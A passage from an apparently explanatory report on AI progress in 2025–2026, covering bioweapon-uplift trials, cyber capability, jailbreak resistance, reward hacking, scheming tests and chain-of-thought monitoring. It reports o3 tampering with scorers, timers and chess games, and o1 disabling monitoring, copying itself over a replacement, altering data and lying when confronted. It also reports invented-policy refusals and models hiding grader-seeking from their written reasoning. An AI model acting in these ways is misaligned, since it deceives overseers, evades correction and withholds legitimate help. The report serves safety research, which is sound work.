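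The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested models with its own questions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly found that every leading model AISI was testing by late 2025 beat human experts at troubleshooting experiments. In biology, the experts scored 44%, and the best models scored almost 1.9 times as high.

### Safeguards added as a precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, with stronger protections than any of its earlier models had. This level is meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain, produce or deploy weapons of the four kinds above. Claude Opus 4 had done clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on related tests, and some outside testers thought it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic hadn't determined that the model crossed the threshold for this level,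 but it couldn't rule that out. Its announcement explained that its policy requires the stronger protections unless it has established that a model is far enough below the threshold.

OpenAI took a similar step in July with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the model as having High biological and chemical capability, which OpenAI defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached this level, but argued that a series of small improvements could together move a model past the threshold. According to Fortune (2025), one staff member said publicly that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". In August, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the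 same way, again as a precaution.

Google DeepMind also added safeguards for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted in the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* that all three companies did so because their tests couldn't rule out that the models could help people create biological weapons.

OpenAI's evidence did not show whether ChatGPT agent was dangerous or the tests were too weak to rule danger out. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version trained not to refuse requests. They thought it could turn days of research into minutes, particularly for graduate students and others with laboratory experience. But it gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced user back by months, and a beginner would still need practical skills and judgement. The companies had good reason to be cautious, but none of them had shown that its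 model would enable a novice to succeed.

### Trials with novices

The most direct way to measure how much a model helps novices is to give some of them the model, give others only the internet, and compare how far they get. Researchers call the difference uplift. In an article for METR (2026), a co-author of the largest such trial wrote that it was still unclear in early 2025 how much uplift o3's virology score implied.

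That trial took place in a real laboratory from June to August 2025. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks, ranging from accurate pipetting to producing a harmless virus. About half could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

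With so few successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had sized the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of experienced forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. They predicted 12% without models and 27% with them, which was also much too high.

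Other results suggested a smaller benefit. Among people with models, 68.8% kept cells growing through the required stages, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the planned comparison. Together, the results make a large effect unlikely for these models and users, but a modest one is quite plausible.

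The participants' chat logs help explain why the models' test scores didn't lead to more success. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, mistakes a novice may not notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study of Los Alamos National Laboratory employees, likewise notes that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for people untrained in biology.

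Newer models may remove some of these obstacles, though manual skill is harder for a model to supply. ChatGPT agent got a perfect score in nearly every run of a task that involved designing DNA fragments when SecureBio tested it in July 2025.

Models helped much more with work done entirely at a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Access to models brought no gain on a long virology design exercise, perhaps because every participant had received the key scientific paper. On many of the problems, the models did better alone than with a novice using them.

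AISI found that models also helped non-experts write laboratory protocols, raising their odds of writing a feasible one to 4.7 times those of people using only the internet. (If 20% succeeded with the internet alone, about 54% would succeed with a model.) AISI also mentions internal studies in which novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, with heavier users more likely to succeed. In Active Site's trial, heavier use didn't predict success at growing cells. The difference might come from the tasks, or from keener participants both using the model more and working harder. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

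In some studies, novices only write attack plans. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had specialists grade plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons without knowing who had used a model. Some model-assisted plans contained instructions as good as an expert's, but the study confirmed a material improvement over internet-only plans only for radiological weapons. An expert-quality plan is therefore weak evidence of uplift unless it is compared with what the same person could have written using a search engine.

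A small trial can also give false reassurance. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared Beam with Kimi K3 in a five-hour planning exercise and concluded that neither model gave novices material help. It also acknowledged that the sample was small, contained a significant outlier and produced no statistically significant result. Such a trial can't show that the models give no help, and comparing two models doesn't measure how much either helps beyond what novices could find on the internet.

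The best evidence so far shows that models help substantially with biology done on a computer and at most modestly with laboratory work. But Active Site's participants used models from mid-2025, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the laboratory result is weak evidence about the current risk.

### Cyber skills at a fixed token budget

In cybersecurity, a model can usually carry out each step itself and immediately see whether it worked, so a user's lack of manual skill is much less of an obstacle. Even so, o1's low risk rating was justified by its results. With 12 attempts at each practice hacking challenge, it solved 46% of the high-school-level challenges and 13% of the professional-level ones.

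AISI tracks progress since then with time horizons like METR's, but for 80% success instead of 50%. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained test systems. AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that later models can't score higher merely by running longer. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes under these conditions.

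In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised that estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the faster trend, but AISI couldn't yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

The February estimate doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving any one out gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's software results. The task lengths are less certain. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12.

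Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of those tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. With so few failures, AISI can't say how long a task must be before these models become unreliable. METR had the same problem with its own tasks. The results also understate what the models can do because AISI limits their tokens. Without that limit, their success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon at all. However, the test systems are easier targets than a real network with people defending it, so a long horizon doesn't mean a model could break into one.

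Defenders can use the same skills, and AISI says they have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has published advice on using AI for this purpose. Developers were then controlling access to the strongest cyber capabilities, but AISI warned that access might spread over time and urged organizations to strengthen their basic security first.

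### Reasoning about safety rules

Reasoning can also make a model harder to misuse. Before answering, a reasoning model can use its chain of thought to compare a request with its developer's rules. This makes it more likely to notice, for example, that a fictional story disguises a request for dangerous instructions. OpenAI credits this ability for much of o1's improvement in safety.

The best-known evidence comes from StrongREJECT, a test that applies known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI counted only the 10% of techniques that worked best on each request. On a scale where 1 is completely safe, GPT-4o scored 0.22 and o1-preview 0.84, according to the results OpenAI published when it announced o1. The system card for the full o1 gives a more mixed picture:

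| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to difficult harmful requests | 71.3% | 92% |
| Answers given to harmless requests that sound harmful | 92.4% | 94% |
| A math tutor keeps the solution secret, as the system message instructs | 33% | 95% |
| The model avoids a phrase that the developer has banned | 82% | 70% |
| Successful attacks in a public contest, harmful text | about 3.5% | 6% |

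The first two results show that o1 became safer without refusing more harmless requests. But in the contest, people trying to get violent or self-harm content succeeded slightly more often against o1. OpenAI found that once someone got past o1's refusals, the model gave longer and more detailed answers, which were more likely to count as seriously harmful.

A model that reasons about rules can also refuse requests it should answer because it gets the rules wrong. In one case, o1 refused to help with a study plan for a university application after its chain of thought wrongly treated the request as academic cheating. OpenAI found answers withheld because of invented policies in about 0.09% of 100,000 test responses.

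The gains have held up well against familiar attacks. In 2025 both o3 and ChatGPT agent gave safe responses to about 99% of StrongREJECT prompts, though OpenAI had changed the scoring, so that figure isn't comparable with o1-preview's 0.84. New attacks are much harder to block. AISI has found a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it has tested. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten tries could still get around safeguards about half the time. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, although much of that information also has legitimate uses.

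The safeguards take more work to defeat than they used to. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that the time an expert needed to get biological misuse information rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. Reasoning about rules can explain only part of this increase, because developers had also added other defenses. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used separate models that check requests and answers in real time and block help with biological weapons. Outside testers still found a few potentially effective ways around them, and Anthropic says it has identified fixes.

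AISI also found almost no relationship between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack, with capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation. The effort developers put into defenses seemed to matter much more. So better reasoning doesn't make a model safe by itself, even if it helps the model apply its rules.

These defenses do little to prevent misuse of open-weight models, which include many leading Chinese models. Anyone who downloads one can cheaply train away its refusals and run it without outside filters. In its 2025 report, AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Safeguards on closed models can therefore delay wide access to a dangerous capability by some months, giving defenders time to prepare.

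## Reward hacking, deception and what the written reasoning reveals

Reasoning models also caused concern in 2025 by cheating on ordinary tasks and misleading the people who set them, even when no user intended harm. Much of this behavior probably comes from the same automatic checks that made reasoning training so effective.

### Passing the check without doing the task

Suppose a model has to write a program that determines whether a whole number is prime, and the program is tested on 2, 7, 9 and 10. A program that returns "prime" for 2 and 7 and "not prime" for everything else passes. It is wrong about 3, 5, 11 and every other prime, but it earns the model the same reward as a correct program would. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the test instead of doing the intended task.

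In the earlier example of a training step, 2 answers in a group of 8 passed, and each got an advantage of +1.73. If one of those two is the fake prime checker, training reinforces it just as strongly as the correct program.

On hard problems, training can favor cheating over honest attempts. Suppose 90% of a model's attempts are honest and pass one time in ten, while the other 10% exploit the tests and always pass. The mean reward is then 0.19 and the standard deviation 0.392. Each exploiting attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.19)/0.392 = +2.07, while the honest attempts average (0.1 − 0.19)/0.392 = −0.23. Training therefore makes the exploit more common and discourages honest attempts overall, though it still reinforces the few that pass. Wen and colleagues' argument that grading final answers favors sound reasoning fails here because it assumes that sound reasoning earns the reward more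 often than unsound reasoning does.

Testing more numbers would catch the fake prime checker, but real software has far more possible inputs than anyone can test. A model that can run commands may also be able to access the scoring program.

### What testers saw in 2025

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The program looked up and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, and interfered with the timer so that it appeared to finish almost instantly. In another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

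The rate of reward hacking depended heavily on the task. In tests of an early version of o3, METR found it in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of difficult AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function there, though the tasks were also harder. These counts are probably too low. METR used two methods to find suspicious runs, and when it tried both on an older Claude model, only two of the five cases found were caught by both methods.

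A model earns no reward during a test, so METR interprets the cheating as a habit carried over from training. The cheating doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding the task. After o3 had planned the timer trick, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time, though on some other tasks it reliably said yes. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, made almost no difference. It still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. METR concedes that this scenario was contrived and that o3 may have recognized this.

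People who did METR's tasks could earn more by scoring higher, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way. But they had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did that.

Palisade Research, which studies the dangerous capabilities of AI systems, also saw frequent cheating when it told models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, reports that o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs and never won normally. The older o1-preview tried to tamper in 36% of 123 runs. Because the models could follow the instruction only by cheating, these rates are a poor guide to how often they cheat in ordinary work.

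None of these tests compared a model before and after reasoning training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) made this comparison with four pairs of open-weight models in eight settings. In two settings, the task was to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong output, so only an incorrect program could pass them all. The model could also decline to submit anything. In another setting, the task was to summarize several articles, one of which was missing, and the model could get full marks by inventing a summary of the missing article. A customer service setting measured whether the model withheld a rating link from angry customers.

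Reasoning training increased the rate of this behavior in all four pairs of models, by 32% to 170%. DeepSeek-R1 showed it 56% more often than DeepSeek-V3. On average, the rate quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others, which makes sense if models learn the behavior mainly from training on code. Some of the increase comes from greater ability, though, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough into a complicated task to cheat at it.

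Letting a model reason for longer affected cheating much less than the training did. All six models in that comparison cheated more at high effort than at low effort, but the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. The two Claude models cheated at least as often with reasoning off as at any other setting.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that telling a model not to exploit a specific feature of its environment greatly reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. METR's instructions to o3 were more general, which may be why they had little effect.

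METR considered the cheating it had seen annoying but fairly harmless, since o3 described what it was doing and its programs usually failed in obvious ways. It was more worried about AI doing research. Progress in capabilities is fairly easy to measure, while progress in safety is not, so a tendency to meet a test's literal criteria rather than its intent would hold back safety research more than capabilities research. METR also warned against penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, because this can teach the model to cheat less visibly. It preferred to fix the flaw in the scoring program.

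### Apollo Research's tests of o1

Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, tested whether o1 would covertly pursue goals that differ from those of its developer or user, a behavior Apollo calls scheming. Scheming is more serious than cheating on a coding test, which doesn't require any plan against the developer. OpenAI summarized Apollo's results in the o1 system card in December 2024.

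In Apollo's tests, a message from the developer gave o1 a goal and, in most runs, told it to pursue that goal strongly. While running commands on a computer to complete a task, o1 then found clear evidence that the developer or user wanted something else. It could adopt their goal, openly keep to its own, or pretend to cooperate while working towards its own. Apollo designed this conflict so that pretending would work best.

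| Conduct | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o1, not told to pursue its goal strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to switch off what it took to be its monitoring | 0% | 4% | 5% | 1% |
| Tried to copy itself over a replacement model | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Secretly altered data to suit its goal | 0% | 26% | 19% | 6% |

These figures show that o1 could scheme in simple settings, which GPT-4o never did in the same tests. They are much weaker evidence of how often o1 would scheme unprompted, because the instruction to pursue a goal accounts for most of the effect. Without that instruction, o1 still tampered with data 6% of the time, down from 19%, but even those runs used scenarios in which deception was the best strategy. OpenAI notes that the scenarios don't necessarily represent typical use.

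When Apollo confronted o1 in follow-up interviews about having altered data, o1 denied it or invented an explanation 99% of the time, compared with 71% for o1-preview. Without the instruction to pursue its goal, o1's rate fell only to 95%. So the prompt had a large effect on whether o1 misbehaved but very little on whether it lied afterwards.

Apollo thought o1 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming because it was not yet good enough at acting on its own, though the tests weren't designed to measure that risk. Apollo recommended monitoring models' chains of thought for scheming in high-stakes work, such as automated AI research.

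To look for deception in more ordinary conditions, OpenAI had GPT-4o read o1-preview's chains of thought and answers for about 100,000 artificial ChatGPT prompts. GPT-4o flagged 0.17% of them. About half of these were the invented policies described earlier. In another 43 cases, o1-preview gave made-up information even though its chain of thought suggested the information was false. Most of these were references to articles or books that it couldn't look up. OpenAI found no case in which o1-preview deceived a user for any purpose other than satisfying the request. GPT-4o had been 92% accurate on a small set of known examples, so it could have missed some cases.

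### Learning to please the grader

A model that cheats at coding tests might have learned only a few tricks, or it might have learned a broader strategy of working out what the grader rewards and supplying it. These are hard to tell apart because a model that aims for the grader's approval behaves just like one that aims to do the real task whenever the grader rewards the right thing. In a well-known video game experiment, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right instead, which became apparent only when the coin was placed elsewhere.

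Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to move the coin. They work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, which gave them access to stages of o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each stage on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Their measure, for any behavior $f$, is

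$$\text{gap}=R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{leadership doesn't})-R(\text{leadership wants } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

where $R$ is how often the model does $f$. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

This design addresses two problems. If the prompt simply stated what the grader wanted, the model might disbelieve it or realize it was being tested. If the documents described only the grader's wishes, a helpful model might assume that users wanted the same thing.

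In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then found it couldn't finish the job without it. The late stage of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 points. For an early stage, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. The result was similar in a second task, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

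The late-stage model already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task therefore changed almost nothing, and nearly all of the gap came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. This fits the idea that the model had assumed all along that finishing would earn its reward. It also means that the model could look honest in a safety test merely because it guessed that the test was grading honesty.

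Højmark and colleagues also ran the experiment on harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, leadership and an invented European law, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. Its preferences among the other three changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

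The researchers tested the method on models deliberately trained to please one party, and it usually identified the right one. It also detected the effect of training models to cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes two open-weight models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to reward-hack. The gap on one coding habit rose from 33 to 86 points in the first model. It changed far less in the second, which Redwood thought had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

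All this is good evidence about one training run at one company, before any safety training, but it may not hold everywhere. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developer published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was a course project, and Olmo may be a weak test. Of the four pairs that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared, the one with an Olmo 3 model showed the smallest increase in cheating. Still, vigji's result suggests that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards doesn't always produce a model that tries to satisfy its grader.

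Newer theoretical work tries to explain why training sometimes teaches models to reason about what the grader wants. Suppose a model gets 10,000 training updates spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind is reinforced in about 100 updates, while a habit of asking what the grader wants could be reinforced in all 10,000. With 1,000 kinds of task, each trick gets only about 10 updates, but the general habit could still get all 10,000. *Physics of RL* also finds, in a toy model, that more varied training favors the general habit. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to prevail, and the boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

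Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, turned this sort of argument into a general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their "Trait Selection Decomposition", which they tested on several training setups, separates the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training so that researchers can measure each one. It also predicts that more varied training at a fixed amount of compute favors strategies that work across tasks, including seeking reward. This is awkward for developers, because adding variety is the usual way to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks.

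### When the written reasoning is good evidence

Such motives are sometimes plainly visible in the chain of thought. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

METR checked some of o3's reasoning through a pilot arrangement with OpenAI. It built a classifier to look for reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on the hidden chains of thought from 2,752 of METR's past queries. OpenAI then shared the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 random ones. METR confirmed that the classifier had correctly identified reasoning about cheating, and that this reasoning closely matched o3's visible output. The chains were terse and often not in full sentences, but people could follow them.

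Whether a chain of thought can be trusted in general depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it states the factors that determined the answer. We have good reason to expect faithfulness on hard tasks, because a model has to write down intermediate results when a problem has too many dependent steps for a single pass. Likewise, if a model can't work out a complicated plan to deceive someone without writing, a reader should be able to see at least some of the plan.

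On easy questions, a model can use a clue to reach an answer in one pass, without needing to write out its reasoning, and then write a plausible derivation that omits the clue. Training that rewards the final answer doesn't prevent this, because the reward is the same whether or not the written reasoning fully explains how the model reached that answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favored the answer and a note presenting the answer as information obtained through unauthorized access. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so a faithful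 chain of thought should have mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%.

In a second experiment, Anthropic trained models in six settings, each with a known flaw that could be exploited for reward. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the settings their written reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time, so a monitor relying on those mentions would have missed nearly all the cheating in those five.

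These results show that a chain of thought with no sign of bad intent doesn't prove the model had none. They don't show that a model could hide a long plan, because using the hints took almost no reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested hints so complicated that a model had to work through them to use them, and the chains of thought nearly always showed it doing so. Even with simpler hints, a second model reading the chain could usually tell when a hint had been used, whether or not the first model acknowledged it.

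METR's interpretation seems more useful for the dangers that matter most, which involve many steps, and Anthropic's for small influences on a single decision, such as a bias or a wish to please the grader. Measurements from 2026 support that caution. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that the two stages of o3 acted to satisfy the grader in 39–42% of runs but reasoned about it in writing in only 30–32%. So in at least 7% of runs, the model must have tried to satisfy the grader without mentioning it.

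Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic did this with a monitor and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the chain of thought mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased over training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward, which shows that the awareness affected what the model did. A model can still be aware of a grader without trying to satisfy it.

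### Who can read it, and for how long

When OpenAI announced o1, it argued that the chain of thought is useful for monitoring only if the model can write it freely, so the company couldn't train the chain to follow its policies or to please users. Such a chain may contain things that a company wouldn't want to publish, which was one reason OpenAI hid it. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding it had "disadvantages" and tried to make up for them partly by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the chain in its answer.

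The first part of this argument is sound and is consistent with METR's warning about penalizing what a monitor sees. But it only justifies not training on the chain, and doesn't justify withholding it from independent testers. Apollo couldn't see the raw reasoning when it tested o1 for scheming, so it had to prompt the model for short summaries. A model that denies its actions 99% of the time is not a reliable source for such summaries. METR could read only the 25 chains that OpenAI chose to send, although it described the arrangement as a promising way for outsiders to check a model without exposing a company's secrets.

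Ordinary users also lose useful information when a model's reasoning is hidden. When o1-preview made up references, its chain of thought contained evidence that it had identified them as false, but a user who saw only a list of plausible papers had no warning. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as R1 can read everything it writes.

In July 2025 about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities and safety organizations jointly warned that even developers might lose the ability to read models' reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity. More reinforcement learning could push written reasoning away from ordinary language, since training rewards the result and not the wording. Developers might also train the written reasoning to look good, which would make it a less reliable record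 of how the model reasons. New designs might let models reason in internal numbers and write little or nothing. The researchers asked developers to measure how well a monitor can read each model's reasoning, and to consider the results when deciding how to train and release it.

Models may also need to write down less of their reasoning. The reason for trusting chains of thought on hard tasks applies only when a model can't do the task without them, and models are becoming able to do harder tasks without them. By the estimate described earlier, GPT-6 Astra succeeds about half the time, with no written reasoning, on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. Monitoring can no longer rely on the important steps being written down for tasks of that size.

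## DeepSeek-R1 and competition between the United States and China

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1's parameters under a licence that allowed commercial use. Its free app showed users the model's whole chain of thought, while OpenAI hid o1's. In DeepSeek's own comparison, R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME and o1 scored 79.2%, but o1 led on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, 75.7% to 71.5%. DeepSeek charged developers $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suspected that R1 drew so much attention largely because people could watch it reason.

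### The sell-off

Investors reacted a week later. On 27 January, shares of Nvidia, whose chips most developers use to train and run models, fell nearly 17%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in history. The Nasdaq fell 3.1%, and Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each dropped more than 10%, according to *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* in Tom's Hardware.

Investors reasoned that if a little-known company could train a leading model for a few million dollars, the industry might not need all the chips it was buying. Nvidia praised R1 as "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling", another name for using more inference compute, as quoted in *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Nvidia had an interest in saying this, but it was a fair point, because a model that writes thousands of tokens before each answer needs a lot of chips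 to run, however cheap it was to train.

DeepSeek had published its training cost with V3 in December, and investors had barely reacted. Nvidia's shares fell in late January, after R1 became popular and DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US download chart. Amodei called the fall "baffling". Nvidia recovered the loss within months and in October 2025 became the first company worth $5 trillion, so the sell-off was a poor forecast of demand for chips.

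The political reaction lasted longer than the market reaction. President Trump said on the day of the sell-off that DeepSeek should be "a wake-up call for our industries". The investor Marc Andreessen had already called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

The widely cited training cost figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1. DeepSeek multiplied the GPU-hours of the final training run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It used the same method in the Nature supplement on R1 to calculate the cost of the later reasoning training.

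| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: adapting it to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The first three rows add up to about $5.6 million and the last three to $294,000. Repeating R1 from scratch would mean paying for both, because the $294,000 covers only adding reasoning to an existing model.

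Neither sum includes the cost of staff, failed runs or the experiments that led to the design. The V3 report states that its figure excludes earlier research. For R1, DeepSeek also did preparatory work with a smaller model on older chips.

The hardware cost much more than the rental price suggests. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would have taken about 57 days. Amodei cited reports, which he couldn't confirm, that the company had about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, worth around $1 billion. At that price of $20,000 a chip, the 2,048 used for V3 would have cost about $41 million to buy, and they were 4% of the reported total. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek's spending as a company was "not vastly different" from that of American AI labs.

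Much of the alarm came from comparing the cost of one training run in China with the total budgets of American companies. A better comparison is with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Amodei says cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. V3 was still several times cheaper, but Amodei argues that this was normal progress. He estimates that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. V3 came out roughly a year after the American models were trained, and he judged it weak enough to explain another twofold difference in cost. A model eight times cheaper would therefore be on trend. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits his description of Sonnet's cost.

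The fourfold rate and the factor of two are both guesses by Amodei, who runs a competitor of DeepSeek. He still credits DeepSeek with impressive engineering in V3 and considers it geopolitically significant that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected saving. He is less impressed by R1, which he thinks cost little to produce because reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that small amounts of computation brought large gains.

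### Did the chip controls fail?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with weaker versions for the Chinese market. The H800, which DeepSeek used for V3 and R1, could be sold there legally until the United States tightened the rules in October 2023. Nvidia then offered the H20, which is less suited to training but good at generating text.

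Critics saw R1 as proof that the controls had failed, or even backfired, because a shortage of chips had forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, says that Chinese labs found ways to cut the complexity of attention calculations about tenfold because they couldn't simply use more chips. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others, and it takes more computation as the text gets longer.

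Amodei disagrees that scarcity drove DeepSeek's innovations. On the reported figures, the company still had a third to half as many chips as the major American developers. It had probably bought many of them legally, before export controls covered them, and some of the rest may have been smuggled. R1 was therefore a test of the early controls, which had loopholes. Amodei also thinks the controls could never have kept out a few tens of thousands of chips. However, he expected the most powerful models of 2026 and 2027 to require millions. He thinks a billion dollars of trade can be hidden, but doubts that a hundred billion can.

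He also argued that more efficient methods don't remove the advantage of having more chips, because developers tend to spend the savings on better models. If a new method halves the cost of reaching any given level of performance, a developer with $10 million can get what used to cost $20 million, but one with $1 billion can get what used to cost $2 billion. The developer with more chips has to learn the method first, but DeepSeek had published its methods, which made them easy to learn.

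In a 2024 interview, before R1 existed, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. His remark gave some support to those who argued that US export controls were working, since the controls were evidently a burden even if they didn't prevent R1. How much better a model DeepSeek would have built without them is unknown, and the conclusions of both supporters and critics of the controls depend on it.

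Amodei wanted to ban the H20 as well, and reasoning models strengthened the case for a ban. Their long answers and their reinforcement learning both depend on generating text, which the H20 does well.

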